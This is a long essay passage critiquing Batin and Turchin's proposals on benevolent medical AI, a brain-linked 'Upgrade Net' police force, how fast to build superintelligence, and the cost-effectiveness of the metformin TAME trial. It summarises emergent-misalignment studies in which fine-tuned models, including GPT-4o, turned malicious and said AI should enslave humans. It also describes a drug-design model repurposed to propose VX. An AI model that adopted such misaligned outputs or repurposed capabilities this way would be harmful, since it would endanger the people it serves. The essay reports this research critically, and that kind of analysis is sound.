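Turchin suggested that if the orthogonality thesis has exceptions, an AI built to cure people would be more likely to have benevolence as its final goal. That is possible, but the pi machine is frightening because its intelligence does nothing to improve its goal. The case for medical AI therefore depends on doubts about the same principle that makes the book's warning persuasive. Batin and colleagues give no reason to think that medicine is one of the exceptions.

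The purpose of medical software can be changed easily. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe how they changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The program had no values that could prevent this, and it designed poisons using what it had learned about keeping drugs safe.

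Language models are a better test of whether an AI can absorb values from its work, because their behaviour in one area can spread to others. Researchers call the harmful form of this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't tell them. They then asked the model a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, and about a fifth of its answers were harmful, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something about the intention behind it.

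Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training small open models on harmful medical advice. The models became malicious on other subjects as well. With this and similar sets of bad advice, up to 40% of the answers to test questions were misaligned. So work in medicine does not protect a model from misalignment, since the way it treats people in its training examples carries over to other subjects.

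Batin and colleagues could still take some comfort from this, because if training on bad medical advice makes a model malicious, training on good medical advice might make it caring. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on a few hundred good examples returned a misaligned model to normal behaviour. But their model had behaved well before its harmful training, so the examples may have restored that behaviour without teaching new values. The ease of the repair is also a problem for the premise that an AI keeps its makers' values, because if a few hundred examples can change a model's behaviour so much, its values depend on whoever trained it last.

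The most capable AI systems are general-purpose models rather than medical ones. They can now design proteins, but they also write software and answer questions about law, and medicine is only part of their training and of their makers' business. A medical AGI would have to overtake these systems before its values could matter much, and the 2017 paper does not explain how it would.

A state can want longer lives for its own citizens and weapons to use against others. In *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, Batin says the ideology of life extension is "inherently anti-war", yet the government that invaded Ukraine is also behind Russia's huge programme against ageing. A medical AI built by such a state would not be safe for everyone if it kept its maker's values.

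### The Upgrade Net as a police force

The Upgrade Net is the more original part of the argument because it is meant to avoid programming values altogether. Batin and colleagues describe two ways to build it. One starts with implants like those from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. They expected these to treat depression first. A simple implant could also regulate emotions and so prevent suicide and road rage. Doctors would then learn to treat other mental illnesses and later to enhance healthy people, who could eventually join a network.

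The other way starts with patients' organisations, and Batin and colleagues cite Batin's small group, Open Longevity, as an example. Members would at first share information, raise money, take part in trials and campaign together. Later they would connect their brains directly. An AI "firewall" would control which thoughts each person shared, and an AI "dispatcher" would keep track of conversations and supply pictures and references. Each member would then get an AGI assistant that worked as an extra layer of the brain. In the end, human minds and superintelligence would merge into one system, though people could keep as much independence as they liked.

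Batin and colleagues also write that this network could act as "a global police force", identifying "potential terrorist behavior" and other threats. It would find dangerous AI systems, prevent new ones from appearing and remove the need to build them. They think the network as a whole would have the power of a superintelligence, but that people could trust it because uploaded humans already have human values.

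Human values are a weak guarantee, since terrorists and the secret police have them too. The network's first members would also be unusual, because they would come from groups that fight ageing, and most people in the Singapore survey did not share those groups' wish for a radically longer life. Such a network might be perfectly aligned with its members and still impose their wishes on everyone else.

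The word "potential" is also worrying, because police who act on potential behaviour punish people for what they might do, and this force would have access to its members' thoughts. Whoever controlled the firewall could open it. An implant that calms a furious driver could also calm a protester. Batin knows this kind of danger first-hand from campaigning in Russia. He and his colleagues do not say who would supervise the network or how anyone could leave it.

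It is also doubtful that the people inside would stay in charge. Turchin expected a human mind within the system to direct its goals, but if the machine part thinks thousands of times faster, the human part may end up approving plans it cannot check. Batin and colleagues compare the AGI assistant to an outer layer of the brain, but unlike the brain, the assistant would receive software updates from a company.

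Timing may be the most serious difficulty, because a police force against dangerous AI has to exist before the dangerous AI does. Batin and colleagues report Bostrom's view that the era of human-level AI will be brief, because such a system would soon improve itself into a superintelligence. The Upgrade Net would have to be ready by then, but it needs implants that can carry thoughts between people. No such implant exists yet, and one would need many years of medical trials. Meanwhile, general-purpose AI is already proving famous conjectures in mathematics. If general-purpose AI leads to superintelligence, the network will come too late to police it.

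### Haste or caution

Despite the danger, Batin and Turchin have a strong reason to hurry. Batin and colleagues cite Bostrom for the figure that 100,000 lives are lost for each day's delay in creating a superintelligence able to reverse ageing. At that rate, a year's delay would mean 36.5 million deaths, and even a short pause would mean many.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself drew a different lesson from the losses caused by delay. He considers how many people could live happily if humanity used very advanced technology to settle the reachable universe. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while each year of delay prevents only some. He concludes that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make technological development as safe as possible instead of as fast as possible. Batin and colleagues mention the losses from delay but not this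 conclusion.

They could fairly reply that they are trying to save people who are alive now, not people who might one day live in other galaxies. Bostrom (2026) examines that position in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he takes a person-affecting stance, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best date for building superintelligence even earlier.

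A simple calculation shows why. Suppose people have $R$ years left on average without superintelligence and would have $L$ years with it, but that it kills everyone at once with probability $p$. Building it raises life expectancy if

$$(1-p)L > R, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1 - \frac{R}{L}.$$

The limit is 96.6% if $R$ is 40 years and $L$ is 1,190 years, which is the more cautious estimate for people who do not age. Bostrom's simplest model gives almost the same answer, 97%. The model shows only that life expectancy rises as long as the risk is below that level, and he did not mean that a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable. It leaves out important considerations, including the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth.

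The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The practical choice is usually between building it now and building it later, when it might be safer, and in that comparison the case for caution is much stronger. The 36.5 million lives lost in a year's delay are 0.44% of the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive. If a year of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.44 percentage points, waiting saves more of these people than it loses. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9%, for example, would save an expected 83 million.

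The main question is whether a pause would make AI that much safer, and nobody can measure this. If researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them, pausing too early will achieve little. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers might learn the most from a delay. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

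In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had also planned to study the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left it out to keep the paper from growing longer. One critic expected people to quote the paper as a case for acceleration and forget how much it had assumed away. In the discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom is not reassured. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has much to gain from a cure for ageing, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

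Batin's work on geroprotectors offers a better way to reconcile life extension with AI safety than the claim that medical AI is kind. The harm from delaying superintelligence depends on how many people die waiting for it. If a treatment halved everyone's risk of dying from ageing, a year's delay would at first mean about 18 million deaths instead of 36.5 million, and safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.22 percentage points to justify it. Cryonics, if it worked, would reduce the harm further, because frozen people could wait as long as necessary. Batin and colleagues recommend both as ways to survive until superintelligence arrives, but both would also make it easier to accept a delay.

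## What it would cost to save a life by slowing ageing

Soon after the 2017 paper, Batin and Turchin tried to estimate the cost of helping people survive until radical life extension arrives. Turchin, Milova, Anastasia Egorova and Batin (2018) wrote *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with each dollar and often compare charities by the cost of saving a life. The four calculate that a trial of metformin would save lives at 24 cents each.

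Besides money for one trial, the four wanted the movement to add ageing to the causes it favoured, which were global poverty, animal suffering and existential risk. Donors increasingly followed the movement's recommendations, so the four expected this to increase donations and government programmes until a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb became feasible. Batin had long sought such a project through rallies and petitions. The four also hoped to attract partly selfish donors, who might pay for research that could save their own lives.

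### How the trial comes to 24 cents a life

In the model, everyone alive in 2100 gets radical life extension and everyone who dies earlier misses it. Turchin and colleagues therefore count lives saved and ignore the quality of the extra years. They argue that ten more years in poor health are better than three in perfect health if the ten years keep a person alive until radical life extension is available.

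For simplicity, they put five billion births in the single year 2020 and assume that all these people take metformin. Life expectancy is 80, so half of them, 2.5 billion, would reach 2100 without the drug. Metformin adds one year of life, which they equate with 10% lower mortality and therefore 10% more survivors. The trial costs $60 million, so the price is

$$\frac{60 \text{ million dollars}}{0.1 \times 2.5 \text{ billion people}} = 0.24 \text{ dollars per life.}$$

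They compare this with about $1,500 per life saved by malaria bed nets and call the trial 10,000 times cheaper, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 6,000.

Equating one year with 10% is reasonable, because under the Gompertz law, cutting a person's risk of death by 10% gives them the risk of someone about a year younger. But 10% lower mortality does not produce 10% more survivors. The drug would prevent a tenth of the deaths each year, and some of the people it saved would still die before 2100. If half the cohort would survive without the drug, the share of survivors rises from 0.5 to $0.5^{0.9} \approx 0.536$, which is about 7% more survivors, or 180 million people at $0.33 each.

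The draft is also inconsistent. Its abstract gives the gain as three extra years of life, but the figure of 250 million lives is based on one. Three years would save about 490 million lives at 12 cents each. The number of lives lost by delaying the trial for a year is 3.12 million in one paragraph and almost 10 million in the next. The smaller figure is 250 million divided by 80, and the larger is about three times that, so it may be left over from a version based on three extra years.

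A more serious error is to put all five billion births in 2020, so that everyone reaches a dangerous age just as the cure arrives. Turchin later explained that these people would really be born throughout the century. Someone born in 2060 would be only 40 in 2100 and would probably be alive with or without metformin.

By a simpler count, a drug that postpones every death by one year saves the people who would otherwise have died in the last year before the cure. A later estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, puts deaths from ageing around 2100 at 98 million a year. If half of these people took metformin, the trial would save 49 million lives at $1.22 each, which is still very cheap.

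### Objections from the forum

Turchin posted the work on the forum in April 2018 as *[Draft] Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*. One critic thought it overstated the trial's value, perhaps by a factor of several thousand. A factor of 3,000 would raise the cost to $720 a life, about half the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

The critic first objected that the model treats success as certain, although about 90% of drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Turchin replied that metformin had already passed such trials for other conditions. That answers the safety concern but doesn't show that metformin slows ageing in healthy people. Another critic suggested halving the benefit to allow for failure.

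Uptake is a bigger problem. The critic said that no medicine in history had reached half the world, and pointed out that few people take vitamin D for its supposed effect on ageing. Turchin saw this as a marketing problem that vitamin sellers had already solved. He also suggested adding life-extending substances to food, as governments do with iodine in salt, but the draft rules this out for metformin because of its side effects. He was more convincing on access. The critic had assumed a price of $8 a day, but Indian pharmacies sold the drug for about two cents a pill.

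Another reader calculated that even at two cents a day, five billion people would spend about $3 trillion on metformin over 80 years, or $12,000 for each of the 250 million lives saved. Turchin answered that bulk powder was far cheaper and that insurers might pay for the pills, because people who age more slowly put off their medical bills. The reader replied that somebody still has to turn the powder into pills, and the critic replied that medical bills are much lower in poor countries. Still, this objection is weaker than it looks, because the donor pays only for the trial, and many people would gladly pay about $580 for a lifetime's supply if it gave them an extra year of life, whatever happens in 2100.

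The critic also objected that a poor person might gain more from spending the same money on food or ordinary healthcare, and that people who live longer use resources that would have allowed others to be born. Turchin first replied that in an infinite universe those others would be born somewhere else. When the critic asked why, in that case, anyone should fight ageing, Turchin argued that space settlement would eventually make room for far more people. That may be true, but it does not help the particular people who would miss their chance to exist.

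### Whether metformin lengthens life

The draft relies mainly on studies of people with diabetes. It cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which diabetics on metformin had 7% lower mortality than people without diabetes. Under the Gompertz law, that difference would add about nine months of life, a little less than the model assumes. A forum critic suggested instead that doctors move the sickest diabetics to other drugs, leaving unusually healthy patients on metformin.

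The evidence has become more disputed since then. Nir Barzilai, who directs ageing research at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York and is metformin's best-known advocate, discusses this evidence in *Nir Barzilai*, an interview with lifespan.io. A British study had found that diabetics on metformin outlived people without diabetes, but a later Danish study with a similar design found no lasting benefit. Barzilai considers both studies flawed. The Diabetes Prevention Program gave metformin to people at risk of diabetes, and its long follow-up found little effect on ageing. He objects that after the first four years some people in the control group started taking the drug and some in the metformin group stopped. His objection is fair, but it also means that the follow-up can't support metformin.

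Animal results are mixed as well. Barzilai says that metformin lengthens the lives of mice, though less than rapamycin does, and that a new analysis of the American mouse programme found harm in the first half of life and benefit in the second. He says the drug delayed ageing in monkeys by eight years, as measured by gene activity, a biomarker, rather than by lifespan. He now thinks that nobody under 50 without diabetes should take it, whereas in the model people start early in life. Starting at 50 instead would hardly change the number of lives saved, because most deaths from ageing come after that age. *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (Aging-US, 2026) describes a review that still leaves open which people would benefit and how researchers should measure the benefit.

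### A discounted estimate

The table starts with the draft's figure and applies one correction after another. It keeps the $60 million trial and the extra year of life.

| Assumption | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| The draft's own model | 250 million | $0.24 |
| Realistic spread of ages, half of people take metformin | 49 million | $1.22 |
| Only 5% take it | 4.9 million | $12 |
| One chance in five that it works and the trial shows it | 980,000 | $61 |
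| Better drugs replace half of its benefit | 490,000 | $122 |
| Even chance that the cure for ageing comes after metformin's benefits begin | 245,000 | $245 |

The last four rows are guesses. The 5% lies between Turchin's 50% and the 1.3% in the later forum estimate, and the chance of success lies between the two critics' figures. With these assumptions, the price is about a thousand times the original price but still below $1,500.

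The last row depends on AI and could reduce the benefit to nothing. Turchin and colleagues expect metformin to start lengthening lives about 20 years after the trial begins, which means about 2047 for a trial that began in 2027. If a superintelligence ended ageing before then, hardly anyone would owe their survival to the trial. In the 2017 paper's early timetable, AGI arrives by about 2037. Turchin defended 2100 as a very conservative date. It is conservative for AI, but it increases metformin's estimated benefit by giving the drug decades to spread.

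An early superintelligence would have the opposite effect on the value of bed nets. A child saved from malaria today would be about 80 in 2100 and, on the draft's figures, would have roughly an even chance of living to see the cure. Bed nets would therefore cost about $3,000 for each person who reaches radical life extension, and they also give children decades of ordinary life. If the cure came in 2045, most of these children would still be alive, and the cost would fall towards $1,500. A donor who expects superintelligence soon therefore has a good reason to prefer bed nets, even if the donor's goal is radical life extension.

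### What became of the trial

The model uses Barzilai's TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) trial. According to MedPath, it would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and cost $45–70 million. Its main outcome combines heart disease, cancer, cognitive decline and death, so it would not show the effect on lifespan separately. The trial is also too small to measure that effect reliably. If 200 of the 1,500 people on placebo died, a 10% reduction would mean 20 fewer deaths on metformin, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. Turchin and his co-authors accept that proof would take several experiments but include the cost of only one.

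TAME could still be valuable as a precedent, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, has never approved a treatment for ageing itself. Without counting the precedent, the later forum estimate put the cost of saving a life at $170 in its middle case, with a range from $44 to nearly $11,000. On the assumption that the precedent would bring longevity escape velocity 3.6 years closer, the cost fell to 12 cents.

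The result depends almost entirely on those 3.6 years. One commenter found the figure very implausible, partly because AI might automate research first, and the estimate's author later agreed that it was probably much too high. If the trial brought the date forward by only 13 days, a hundredth as much, the price would be about $12. A commenter on *Should Effective Altruists Fund Aging Research?* complained that a newer paper simply assumes $5,500 could bring the reversal of ageing one second closer, compared with the 33 cents a second implied by the 3.6-year estimate.

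TAME has still not begun. A private donation was supposed to complete its budget in 2019, but in 2024 Fight Aging! reported that the trial was still only partly funded (*The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded*). Leslie (2026) reports in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* that a lack of money kept it from starting. In September 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes described Barzilai's big trial as still waiting for funding. Barzilai told lifespan.io that the American agency ARPA-H was now handling TAME.

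Other drugs may set the precedent first. Leslie describes a planned ARPA-H trial of rapamycin, the weight-loss drug semaglutide and another type of diabetes drug in healthy people in their sixties. Barzilai expects the drug company Eli Lilly to run a trial like TAME with a drug from the same family as semaglutide. This is good news for Batin, but it makes a donation to TAME less valuable, because the precedent may be set without TAME. Large obstacles remain. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), a summary of a meeting in May, reports that the FDA's chief scientist said no biomarker of ageing was yet good enough to stand in for a clinical result.

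### A trial that patients paid for

Batin's own organisation proposed a way to run trials despite the shortage of money. Turchin and colleagues point out that most of the cost of a metformin trial comes from organising it, since the drug is so cheap. If volunteers paid for their own tests and shared the results openly, a patients' group could run a trial without drug companies or expensive clinics.

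Open Longevity tried this in 2017 at its Longevity School in Montenegro, a two-week seminar with lectures, exercise and a pilot trial of a calorie-restricted diet. Participants paid for their flights, accommodation and a set of blood tests before and after. One participant provided the space for free, and the organisers' work cost $10,000. Most participants' health indicators improved significantly, according to the draft, which doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the changes. Several more schools followed.

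The school showed that people will pay to take part in an experiment on themselves, but it could not show that the diet worked. The controls were participants who took the tests but did not follow the diet. People who stick to a diet may also exercise more, drink less or start out healthier, and any of these could explain the difference. Two weeks is also too short to measure ageing. Open Longevity could have improved the comparison at little cost by drawing lots to decide who started the diet at once and who waited two weeks. A metformin trial would be harder, because half the people paying for it would have to accept a placebo.

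### Ageing and existential risk

Turchin and colleagues consider fighting ageing and reducing existential risk complementary, because both prevent death, one for individuals and the other for civilisation. They do not want donors to abandon work on existential risk to fund work on ageing. People who expect to live longer have more to lose from a global catastrophe, so they may do more to prevent one. They also suggest that life extension could distract elderly dictators from war, though Russia's government has since pursued life extension and war at the same time. They see one possible conflict between the causes, in gene therapies that use artificial viruses, but simple drugs such as metformin do not carry that risk.

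Complementary causes still compete for the same money. In a world of 10 billion people, saving the 245,000 lives in the discounted estimate is equivalent to cutting extinction risk by about 0.0025 percentage points. A donor who thinks $60 million could reduce the risk by more than that should fund safety first. Even the Lifeboat Foundation's *Why SENS makes sense*, which argues for funding a different ageing-research charity, puts the field "second or third after existential risk mitigation".

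The draft's most unusual argument is that the people trying to make AI safe are ageing. It puts the peak of a physicist's productivity at 48, and in 2018 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky would be 38 and Bostrom 45. If a theory of safe AI takes decades, some of the field's best researchers may decline before they finish it. The concern is reasonable, but metformin would come too late to help them, since Bostrom would be about 74 by the time a trial that began in 2027 started to lengthen lives.
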